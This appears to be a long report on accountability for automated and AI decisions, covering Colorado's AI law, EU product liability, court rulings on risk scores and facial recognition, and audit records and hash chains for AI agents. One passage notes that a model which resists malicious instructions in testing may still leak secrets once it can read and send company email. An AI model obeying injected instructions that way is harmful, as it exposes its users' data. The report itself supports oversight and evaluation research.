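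Supporters of the exchange have a reasonable case. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the 2024 law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new act as moving attention from the technology to its results. Someone refused a flat can do more with a notice and a review than with an assessment in the attorney general's files. A version number is also what British applicants could not find in the public record of the Universal Credit advances model.

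However, rights of this kind help only the people who use them. If the fictional agency cut the payments of all 1,980 people whose correct claims it flagged, and a quarter of them asked for a review that corrected the error nine times in ten, about 445 would get their money back and about 1,535 would not. An assessment that led the agency to add a third identifier before launch would protect some of those people without any action on their part.

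Human review also depends on knowledge from a general assessment. The act requires reviewers to have enough information to understand the software's "material limitations". Developers must tell deployers about known limitations, but nobody has to look for unknown ones. A reviewer who doesn't know that the software confuses people with the same name could examine the wage record, find it genuine and uphold the decision.

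The exchange looks like a loss for people harmed by failures that only statistics reveal, and a gain for people with an obvious mistake in their file. Colorado could have kept both sets of rules. The assessments required by the 2024 law might have been as empty as some entries in the DHS inventory, but nobody can check because the law never took effect.

Claimants at the fictional agency might get neither kind of protection in Colorado. Public benefits are on the act's list, but its definition of a consequential decision excludes activities relating to technology for fraud prevention. An agency could call its scoring system a fraud tool, even if most of the errors it finds are honest mistakes.

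### Whether Colorado can enforce its new law

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. People cannot sue under it, but they can still sue under discrimination law. If a violation can be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can go to court. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work in 2026–27, assuming it needs 0.4 of an extra employee.

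In a federal lawsuit, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has asked the court to block the 2024 law. In April 2026 the court barred the attorney general from enforcing that law, or any replacement passed in that session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on the request. The order does more than postpone enforcement, because a company that sends no notices in January 2027 might never face a penalty for it if the court has still not ruled by then.

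Lawyers disagree on when xAI must file that request. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave it 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation" that replaces it. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the signing of the new act and arrived at 11 June. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) likewise reported that the 28 days would start with either new rules or a new law. But the order can also be read as counting from the adoption of rules under either law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended.

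Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. He published a draft in August and took comments until a hearing on 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft sets detailed standards for when AI materially influences a decision and for what counts as human review (Byte Back, 2026). It would also require a deployer to give the specific principal reasons for an unfavourable outcome, which would tell rejected applicants much more than the act's plain-language description. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) warns that an employer could not use a tool if its supplier can't produce those reasons.

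Business and advocacy groups both object to the draft rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says businesses need at least 12 months to comply. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that the promise isn't binding. The attorney general has so little money for enforcement that he may not be able to afford to do more. EPIC and two other advocacy groups argue that the draft lets deployers avoid responsibility.

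### Disclosure and presumptions in European product liability

A new EU directive on product liability gives some injured people a way to obtain a provider's documents. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules.

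A hospital's AI warning tool might rank a patient with sepsis as low-risk, and she might lose a leg because treatment starts late. To win compensation from the manufacturer, she must normally prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Under Article 9 of the directive, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. That evidence would very likely include the manufacturer's risk assessment. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

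Article 10 then lightens her burden of proof. The court must presume that the tool was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered;
- the tool broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If the tool is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that doctors had already recognised the sepsis and the delay had another cause.

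These rules come closest to connecting a general assessment with one person's case. If the assessment included a warning that the tool often misses sepsis soon after surgery, and she had just had surgery, that warning supports her argument that a defect is likely. But she still needs the log to show what the tool did that night.

A manufacturer has to disclose only evidence that is at its disposal. A claimant has three years to sue once she knows of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but a log can lawfully be deleted after six months. If it has been, the presumption against a manufacturer that withholds evidence probably won't apply, though she might still argue that the missing log makes proof excessively difficult. Her right to compensation normally expires 10 years after the product goes on the market, the same period for which technical documentation must be kept under Article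 18.

The directive gives the benefit claimant almost no help. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not lost income, discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems, including from deployers, in other kinds of claim, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

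### Whether the threat of a lawsuit makes assessors less candid

Companies have a reason to write less in an assessment that might be used in court. Ridgway and colleagues warn businesses that badly framed submissions in California could expose them to litigation. Workplace Privacy Report, a blog for employers' lawyers, links the state's five-year retention rule to future lawsuits and explains that reports omit the names of legal advisers to keep their advice confidential. A company that heeds these warnings might send its most worrying findings to its lawyers and use a vague term such as "data quality" in the report.

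An honest assessor can also look worse in court than a careless one. Two agencies' systems might make the same false match when only one agency had considered that possibility beforehand and recorded it as rare. In a negligence claim, that agency's own document proves that it foresaw the danger, whereas a claimant against the other agency must persuade the court that it should have. People who design assessments should plan for this, especially if they want to keep each team member's scores, because a caseworker who argued for a 6 for occurrence and was overruled would be a strong witness for the claimant.

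Lawyers' warnings show that lawyers advise caution, but not that assessments have become vaguer as a result. A better test would be to compare assessments by similar companies under different evidence rules. The vague answers in Canada's published questionnaires suggest that assessors can be uninformative even when they have little fear of a lawsuit.

Legislators can reduce the incentive to leave concerns out of an assessment by attaching legal consequences to missing evidence too. California's employment rule treats the absence of testing as relevant, and the European directive presumes a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence. Neither works perfectly against an assessor who never writes a concern down, since nobody can disclose a document that doesn't exist. A requirement to measure particular things, such as false-flag rates by group, is harder to evade because a missing number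 is easy to spot.

Another approach is to protect what assessors write. Colorado's 2024 law would have exempted impact assessments from public records requests, and a company could have given one to the attorney general without losing the confidentiality of any legal advice in it. In an enforcement action, a company that followed the rules would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. These protections were later dropped, along with the duty to assess.

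American courts have mostly declined to go further and keep internal safety reviews out of lawsuits. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect the minutes of a ship's safety committee meetings held before an accident, partly because companies have many other reasons to hold such reviews. That reasoning is fairly persuasive for a shipping company, which pays for its own accidents, but less so for a benefits agency, where the claimant bears most of the cost of a mistake.

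American aviation law offers a compromise by keeping the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits while letting the parties use the board's factual findings. A similar rule for the agency would let the claimant see the false-flag rate, the test dates, the system version and the warning about shared names, but would keep the severity scores and the arguments over them out of court. Assessors could then disagree freely in writing, but the claimant would lose the evidence that a caseworker had thought the false match more likely than the agency was willing to admit.

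## Court decisions on general assessments and individual cases

Someone who challenges an automated decision in court usually has little to start with beyond a score, a refusal or an encounter with the police. To use a general assessment, or the lack of one, they have to connect it to what happened to them. Judges in the United States, Canada, Britain and the European Union have ruled on that connection in a handful of cases. Some of these cases involve statistical scores much simpler than current AI models, but a person disputing an AI system's output would face the same questions.

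### A group's risk score in one person's sentence

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether people will offend again. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. He imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

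Other states had tested COMPAS on their own offenders, with mixed results. New York found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 study in California found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study found stronger support for the general score than for the violence score. Wisconsin had not completed its own study. The tool's maker, Northpointe, treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

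Loomis argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy, that the judge had sentenced him as a member of a group, and that the tool took account of his sex. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him on all three points in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court said he could check the accuracy of the 21 questions and answers in the report, including the one that recorded 12 arrests. That check was incomplete, because he could confirm the arrests without learning how much they raised his score. The court also accepted that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both.

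In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court partly agreed with the defendant's objection to group data, accepting that the COMPAS risk assessment tool can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual". According to Wisconsin's corrections department, someone who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision, will score medium or high for violence even if they have never been violent. A judge may consider the score alongside other evidence, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether they can live safely under supervision.

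The court also required every sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores to include written warnings that the method is secret, the scores are based on group data, no validation study has been completed for Wisconsin, the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk, and Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing. These warnings are accurate but hard to use because none gives an error rate, so a judge can't tell whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it.

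Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also objected that her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe. The lawyers at the hearing could say little about how COMPAS works, and she wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get."

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence, concluding that the judge had given the risk scores little or no weight. The judge had listed the scores among his reasons at sentencing, but later said he would have imposed the same sentence without them. That may be true, but nobody can check by repeating the hearing without the scores.

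### Tools that nobody had checked

The lack of a study in Wisconsin did not help Loomis. In Canada, a prisoner won his case because a study was missing, but he gained little from the ruling.

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada used five psychological and statistical tools to judge whether prisoners were psychopaths and how likely they were to reoffend. Results from some of these tools influenced Ewert's security classification, his requests for escorted absences and whether the service would recommend parole. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert first complained about this in 2000. The service acknowledged that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and said it would get an outside opinion,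 but never did.

At the trial, Ewert's expert testified that cultural differences probably affected the results to some degree. He could not say whether the effect was small and tolerable or profound and intolerable, because nobody had done the necessary research. The outcome therefore depended on who had to supply the missing evidence. The Federal Court of Appeal required Ewert to prove that the tools were likely to produce false results.

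In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges ruled that the Correctional Service of Canada had breached a statute requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. Ewert had to show only that the service had not taken those steps, not that its risk assessment tools were inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners. The service had known for years of concerns about their accuracy for this group, but it kept using them without doing any research, even though research was feasible. The court ruled that the service had to do the research if it wanted to keep using the tools for Indigenous prisoners.

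Ewert's constitutional claims failed because of the same gap in the evidence. To show that the practice was arbitrary, he had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection with predicting risk. For his equality claim, he needed evidence that the tools overestimated these prisoners' risk. His expert couldn't estimate the size of any bias, so the expert's evidence proved neither. The majority also noted that the tools could instead lead the service to underestimate the risk from a dangerous prisoner.

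The two dissenting judges read the statute more narrowly, as a duty to keep accurate records. On their reading, the service had to record Ewert's test scores correctly but did not have to find out whether the tests worked. They would have left him to challenge decisions through ordinary judicial review.

After complaining for 18 years, Ewert obtained a declaration that the service had broken the law. The Supreme Court of Canada stressed that this did not invalidate any decision about him, including any that relied on the tools. He would have to bring a separate case to challenge his security classification. The Supreme Court also did not restore the trial judge's order temporarily barring the service from using the results on him.

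### A policy on facial recognition and the choices at each deployment

An English court also ruled against a public body for failing to check a system, and this time the ruling covered particular uses of it. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in the city in March 2018. Cameras scanned passers-by's faces, and software compared them with a watchlist. An officer looked at each possible match before anyone approached the person. On the shopping street, the system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and police made two arrests.

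Bridges objected to the force scanning his face at all under its existing rules, not to a false match. The force had written a data protection impact assessment and an equality impact assessment, and the High Court found both adequate in 2019.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal reversed much of that ruling. Tomlinson's *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2020) reports that the force's use of the technology was not "in accordance with law", and that the force had not carried out a proper data protection assessment or complied with its equality duty.

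The main fault was that the rules for each deployment left individual officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The watchlists could include people of "possible interest" for intelligence purposes, which could mean almost anyone. The data protection assessment failed for a related reason. It was based on the assumption that the existing rules were good enough, so it did not address the risks that this freedom created.

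The judges still considered the use of the technology proportionate overall, according to Gowling WLG's *Facial recognition R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*. A force can therefore scan faces lawfully if it decides in advance who may go on a watchlist and where officers may use the technology. The general assessment can then cover those rules, and officers can record how they applied them on the day.

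The equality ruling resembles *Ewert*. The High Court had excused the force because there was no firm evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal made no finding of bias either, but held that the force should have checked for it. PILA's *England and Wales Court of Appeal finds use of facial recognition technology* (2020) reports that the police had "never sought to satisfy themselves" on this point, through their own tests or independent ones.

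Bridges obtained a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The ruling affected his own case as well as the policy, because human rights law permits this kind of interference only under sufficiently clear rules. Without such rules, scanning him was unlawful on both days, even though the harm to him was slight.

By the time Bridges sued, the police force could not check whether its software had scanned his face. The software deleted unmatched faces at once, and the force kept its camera footage for 31 days. The Court of Appeal noted that the force accepted his word "for pragmatic reasons". Fast deletion protects the privacy of everyone who walks past a camera, but if the force had disputed his claim, Bridges might have had to prove he was scanned after its system had deleted the evidence.

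In 2024 the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker, as his brother, who was on a watchlist, and officers stopped Thompson in the street, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's September 2024 policy in court. They argued that it left officers too much choice about when, where and against whom to use the technology.

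The claimants in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) lost their High Court challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on facial recognition. The judges found that the policy complied with the rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly, as Local Government Lawyer reports. On the day of the ruling in April, the claimants were planning to appeal (Starkey, 2026, *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*).

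Bridges won without any sign that the system had misidentified him, while Thompson lost even though it had misidentified him. The results are consistent because both courts were mainly judging the rules for using the system. The system can make a wrong match even under a clear policy, so the mistake about Thompson did not prove that the policy gave officers too much discretion.

Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the London ruling left significant questions unanswered because the claim was framed narrowly. Racial bias is an obvious one. The judges described the risk of race discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. That remark concerns the claimants' argument and doesn't establish that the software is equally accurate for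 every group.

### Checking one's own result

A policy can be reasonable in general and still be unfair to a person who has no way of checking how it worked in their case. From 2011 to 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers with a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in the test scores of a teacher's students with the average growth across the state. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is:

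teacher's index = (growth of the teacher's students − average growth) / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. A teacher whose students gained three points less than average would have an index of −2.01 if her standard error were 1.49, but −1.99, and a place in the next category up, if it were 1.51. The district had made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

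SAS kept its formulas and software secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores or hire anyone to do it. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than any teacher would get. If somebody found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis and other teachers' scores might change.

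One question before the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) was whether the scores had anything to do with good teaching. The teachers lost on that point because their expert had conceded that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and the US Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". They also lost their claims that the system was too vague and that it denied them equal protection.

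The judge sided with the teachers on the other question, whether a teacher could check that her own score was right. He compared them with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed the urine samples. A description of the laboratory's general methods had not been enough for the controllers, because it could not show whether somebody had mixed up their samples. Similarly, a good validation study of the SAS model would not have shown a teacher whether the district had linked her to the right students.

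The ruling came before trial and allowed this one claim to continue. The district then settled. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' national union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge them. It also paid $237,000 towards legal costs. The teachers had asked for an end to the practice, not damages, and the ruling did not reinstate anyone.

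European data protection law approaches the same problem by requiring an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The refusal was odd because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet had offered only limited explanations and invoked trade secrecy, according to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*. The authorities trying to enforce the ruling needed to know what the company had to tell her.

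In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how (Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*). Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, since few people could learn anything from it. The judges suggested that a company might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result.

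Houston gave its teachers only an overview of its method, which would be too general for this test because of the words "actually applied." A better answer would be, "Your score fell mainly because you moved house three times in two years, and with one move you would have passed." CK could then dispute the number of moves.

As with Article 86 of the AI Act, the explanation need not include a general assessment. CK might learn that moving house counted against her, but not how often the company is wrong about people who move a lot. The ruling also did not get her the phone contract. The case went back to the Austrian court to apply the answer.

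### Who may look at a trade secret

Both courts let the companies keep their trade secrets, but their responses differed. In the Northpointe case, Wisconsin's judges told sentencing judges to be careful. The Houston judge wrote that when an agency's policy of using secret algorithms for serious decisions denies people a fair hearing, the right remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

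Under the European ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. Austria had a rule that generally denied people access when trade secrets were at stake, but the judges held that European law does not allow a government to decide the outcome in advance.

The European approach at least gives the evidence to someone independent. How well it works depends on who that is, because a judge who receives a scoring formula without expert help may understand it no better than Wisconsin's judges understood COMPAS. The person affected may also never see what the judge saw. Houston's approach has a more useful effect on buyers, because a school district that may have to stop using a secret system has good reason to ask, before signing a contract, whether teachers will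 be able to check their scores.

A trade secret usually protects how a product works, so a supplier could often publish error rates without revealing the secret. In *Loomis*, for example, Wisconsin could have tested COMPAS on its own offenders by comparing old scores with later arrests, without seeing the weights.

### Bias tests under legal privilege

Legal privilege can keep the assessment itself secret. A current example is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many American employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He alleges that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disabilities. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2025 the judge refused to narrow the collective action, a lawsuit that other people with the same complaint can join.

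In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Workday's own bias tests would be valuable evidence for Mobley whatever they found. His lawyers asked for data showing which groups the people in Workday's bias-testing datasets belonged to. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the judge accepted this.

On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company, so the privilege covered both, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

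The same order dealt with job applicants' records. Workday's contracts state that its customers own these records, so the judge found that Workday did not control them and could not be forced to produce them (CDF Labor Law (2026)). The evidence is again split between provider and deployer, and Mobley has neither the tests held by Workday, which built the software, nor the applicants' records held by the employers.

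The plaintiffs can still ask employers for their records and pay an expert to run new tests, because privilege normally covers what lawyers and clients tell each other and not the underlying facts. But they would have to approach each employer separately, and many would resist.

One good reason for the privilege is that a company that feared having to publish every test might never ask its lawyers whether its product was legal. But a company that wants credit for its testing, for instance under California's employment rule, will generally have to disclose the tests it relies on, while a company with bad results can withhold them. Courts will therefore tend to see the reassuring tests, much as the public saw mostly passing scores from New York's hiring audits.

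Lawmakers could limit this by requiring companies to run a routine bias test and file or publish the results, because it would be hard to argue that such a test was confidential legal advice.

Judges ruled on Workday's attempts to dismiss parts of *Mobley v. Workday* in March 2026 and again around midyear. Bussing thought the March order changed very little (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). The later order granted Workday's motion in part and left other claims standing (Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). As of August 2026, the case was still open, and no court had decided whether the software discriminates against anyone.

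### Whether the policy or the decision falls

The table leaves out *Dun & Bradstreet*, where nobody challenged a general assessment, and *Mobley*, which is undecided.

| Case | Problem with the general assessment or rules | What happened to the policy | What happened to the single decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | No study of Wisconsin offenders | Judges may still consider the scores, with warnings | The sentence stood |
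| *Ewert* | No research on Indigenous prisoners | The prison service broke the law and had to do research to continue | Nothing, unless he brought a new case |
| *Houston* | No audit, and no way for teachers to check | The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they cannot check | The ruling gave nobody their job back |
| *Bridges* | Unclear rules on watchlists and places; no check for bias | Unlawful as it stood | Both uses were unlawful |
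| *Thompson* | The court found the rules clear enough | Upheld | The false match did not change the result |

A missing or weak assessment mostly counts against the policy, and only if a law required the organisation to check the tool or let people check it themselves. Ewert and Bridges both won without proving that any tool was biased, because the public body had a duty to find out whether it was. Loomis had no such duty to rely on. Without that duty, a missing study hurts the person who complains, because they would need it as evidence.

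Individual decisions are much harder to overturn. An unvalidated tool may still have been right about the person in court, and the decision-maker can usually give other reasons for the outcome. *Bridges* is the exception because the scan itself was the interference, so there was no separate decision that other evidence could justify.

These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. The people who brought them knew that a system had scored or scanned them, while most rejected job applicants don't know this. The civil liberties group Liberty supported Bridges, and a union with more than 6,100 members sued alongside the Houston teachers. Ewert pursued his complaint for nearly two decades. Many other disputes end in a correction or settlement that no law report mentions. The courts also applied different laws, and the Wisconsin ruling doesn't bind judges in other states. The judgments show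 how judges reason, but a claimant can't use them to estimate her chance of winning.

The courts' caution about single decisions is understandable. Suppose the fictional benefits agency cuts the payments on all 2,780 flagged claims, and a judge then finds that the agency never tested its scoring system. If the judge cancels every cut, 1,980 people get back money they were owed, but the agency also resumes paying 800 claims that were wrong. If the judge rules against the policy but leaves the cuts in place, each of the 1,980 has to appeal individually, and many won't.

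The judge could instead order the agency to review all the flagged claims again without the score. None of the courts in the table ordered anything like this. The review would take the agency's ten caseworkers about 46 weeks, with each reviewing six claims a week, but the people with valid claims would not have to prove anything about the software.

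## Technical tests of records that document single decisions

If a judge did order the benefits agency to review its 2,780 flagged claims again, caseworkers would first have to find out what the system had done with each one. An assessment written before launch doesn't contain that information. Caseworkers would need a decision record for each claim, documenting the inputs, the system version, the output, the rules applied and any human review. In 2026 several researchers examined whether such records contain enough to reconstruct a decision, and whether they survive computer failures.

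### A record for one flagged claim

An assessment helps with a disputed decision only if the agency used the assessed system under roughly the conditions the assessor assumed. A good record lets a reader check this. The record below is for the claimant whose payment the agency cut in March 2028 because of wages from a warehouse where she had never worked.

| | In the general assessment | In the record of her claim |
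|---|---|---|
| System version | 2.1, tested in October 2027 | 2.3, in use since February 2028 |
| Conditions | Ten caseworkers; review within a week of the flag | Five caseworkers; review 23 days after the flag |
| Inputs | Wage records matched on name, birth date and a third identifier | Warehouse wages matched on name and birth date; third identifier blank |
| Rules applied | Flag scores of 0.70 or more; ask for documents before holding payment | Score 0.83; payment held on 6 March, before any request for documents |
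| Failure modes checked | False match between people who share a name and birth date; caseworker checks the third identifier | False-match check not done |
| Human review | Caseworker reads the wage record and can overrule the flag | Caseworker upheld the flag 40 seconds after opening the file; no note |

The blank identifier and the skipped check help her most because they suggest a false match. The version change also matters. Nobody has measured how often version 2.3 flags correct claims, so the agency can't assume that the 2% rate in its assessment still holds.

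She can learn from the assessment how often flags are right, whether anyone foresaw false matches, and what the caseworker was supposed to check. Only the record shows which version of the system flagged her, which fields it matched, and whether the caseworker did the check. Neither document shows whether she worked at the warehouse.

The record should also identify the assessment by date. Otherwise the agency might later compare her case with a revised assessment that describes version 2.3.

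If the agency keeps the inputs and the old software, it can rerun the scoring system and check whether the score is 0.83 again. Rerunning an AI agent is much less reliable, because the same task can produce different reasoning, actions and results each time (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). Many failures are also visible only in the agent's trace, the step-by-step log of what it did.

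In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. One logs the cases in which doctors override the model and keeps an audit trail. The other has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah argue that only the first hospital can defend its decision to deploy the model. The first hospital's records would also matter to a patient with a wrong diagnosis, who could use them to find out whether her doctor had disagreed with the model.

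### Tested and deployed configurations

The gap between versions 2.1 and 2.3 illustrates a wider problem. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, point out that a test covers one combination of model, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. A customer who changes any of these may get a different result. A model that resists malicious instructions in a test might still leak secrets once it can read and send company email. Strict access controls, on the other hand, can make a model's weakness harmless.

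Palia and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, want evaluators to list which components match the tested configuration, which have changed, why the result should still hold, and which changes would require a new test. Each evaluation should end with the narrowest claim that the evidence supports and say what the evidence does not establish. The agency's evaluation might end: "For version 2.1, matching on three identifiers, tests on old claims support a false-flag rate of 2%. They do not establish the rate for version 2.3, or for matches on two identifiers." The claimant could use this immediately, because her record shows that both the version and the number of identifiers in her case fall outside the tested conditions.

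Retesting everything after every update would be wasteful, since some updates, such as a new font on the caseworker's screen, don't change who gets a flag. The agency could run the old and new versions on the same few thousand old claims and count how many flags change. If hardly any do, the old error rates are probably still usable.

The proposal is based on its three authors' experience and twelve hypothetical products. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such a record improves decisions.

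### Whether a record contains enough

In June 2026, Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, published a test of whether records suffice to reconstruct a decision by an AI agent. It uses eight questions:

- Who acted?
- On whose authority?
- What was the system allowed to do, and what did it do?
- Which rule or policy applied?
- What evidence supported the decision?
- Which data and other resources did the system use or change?
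- Which versions of the model, instructions and tools were in use?
- How can anyone verify the record?

The claimant's record fails at least two of them. It doesn't identify who authorised the system to hold payments, and it gives no way to tell whether staff edited the record afterwards.

Solozobov generated 64 artificial cases in eight kinds of record. Eight cases were complete. In the other 56, a program removed something, such as the policy or the chain of approvals, or introduced a contradiction about who had acted. Solozobov then used five simple rules and a more detailed scorer to judge whether each record was sufficient.

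| Basis for calling a record sufficient | Records called sufficient | Of these, insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| It includes a trace of the decision | 56 | 48 |
| It includes a file in a valid format | 56 | 48 |
| It includes a ledger entry or similar | 40 | 32 |
| It includes all four of a set of standard documents | 8 | 0 |
| It passes the validity check for its own kind of record | 8 | 0 |
| The detailed scorer finds every necessary answer | 8 | 0 |

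Anyone who accepts a record because a log exists will therefore accept many incomplete ones. But the error rate of 75% (48 of 64) depends on Solozobov's decision to make seven out of eight cases incomplete. The first rule accepted 48 of the 56 incomplete records, or 86%. If only one in ten real records had such gaps, the same rule would be wrong about 9% of the time.

The detailed scorer also judged each of the eight questions separately, and 56.25% of these judgments were right. It got 16 of 64 right on what the system was allowed to do and did. It got 48 right on who acted, but a program could match that by always answering that the evidence was sufficient. Its verdicts on whole records were no better than those of the four-document checklist.

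Fixed rules produced both the gaps and the correct answers, and no person checked them, so the benchmark can't show how common such gaps are in practice. Evidence from real software is indirect. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preventing a harmful action from being able to account for it afterwards. According to Solozobov, the paper reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects. These findings suggest that the projects are a weak basis for trustworthy records, but a security flaw doesn't necessarily mean that a record is missing.

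### Hash chains

A common answer to the question of verification is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from some data, and changing a single character of the data gives a completely different code. In a chain, the code for each record also covers the code before it:

code of record n = hash(code of record n − 1, contents of record n)

Suppose the agency's chain has five records, and somebody edits record 3 to add a false-match check that never took place. The stored code for record 3 no longer matches its contents, so the edit is detectable. An administrator with full access could recalculate that code and all the later ones, so somebody outside the agency should hold a copy of a recent code.

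Suppose a server crashes and loses record 5. Records 1 to 4 still fit together, so the chain passes its check. It has integrity, because nobody has altered the records in it, but it is incomplete. If record 5 documented the decision to hold the claimant's payment, an auditor would find a valid chain with no trace of that decision.

The agency could reduce this risk by printing the record's number and code in its letter to the claimant. She would then have evidence that the record had existed, even if the agency's copy was gone.

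### The crash tests

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of whether a hash chain stays complete when the systems around it fail. Shaw's software, Oathpost, sits between an AI agent and its tools and decides whether each action may go ahead. It saves every decision to a database before answering the agent, and returns an error if it can't save the decision.

Other designs answer first and save the record later, which is faster but riskier. Shaw cites the operators of one corporate AI gateway, who reported that their first such audit queue had silently lost data.

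Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, such as killing the database, cutting the network and filling the storage. He tested each fault and normal operation five times, for a total of 70 runs of 75 seconds each. A separate program sent 155,946 requests, received 125,112 decisions, and compared its own list of the answers with the chain. None of those decisions was missing from the chain, none appeared twice, and every record belonged to a real request.

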